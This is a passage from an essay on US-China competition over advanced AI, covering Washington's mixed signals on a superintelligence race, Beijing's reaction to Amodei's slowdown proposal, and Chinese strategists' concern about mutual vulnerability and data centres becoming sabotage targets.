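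The government's actions are less consistent than its language. In June it restricted Anthropic's best models, which it would not have done if it cared only about speed. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a crash programme to build superintelligence from keeping a general lead in technology, which they saw as Washington's main aim at the end of 2024. A country can pursue a general lead without a crash programme, and rivals then have less reason to attack it.

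Chinese officials describe American policy as an attempt at domination. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", treating a chief executive's personal essay almost as if it were American policy. In the Global Times, a state newspaper, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. His description of the plan is accurate, and it shows why step three will be difficult, since a slowdown that preserves the American lead would require China to accept a permanent disadvantage.

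None of this shows that China is running its own crash programme. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese nuclear strategists value mutual vulnerability, in which each side stays safe because neither can disarm the other. An AI that ended this vulnerability would threaten the basis of China's security, whatever its American builders intended.

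Liu Shaoshan, another researcher in the Global Times, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". American labs make such claims to win support for export controls and government help. If the Chinese government believes the claims, the labs' data centres also become more obvious targets for sabotage.
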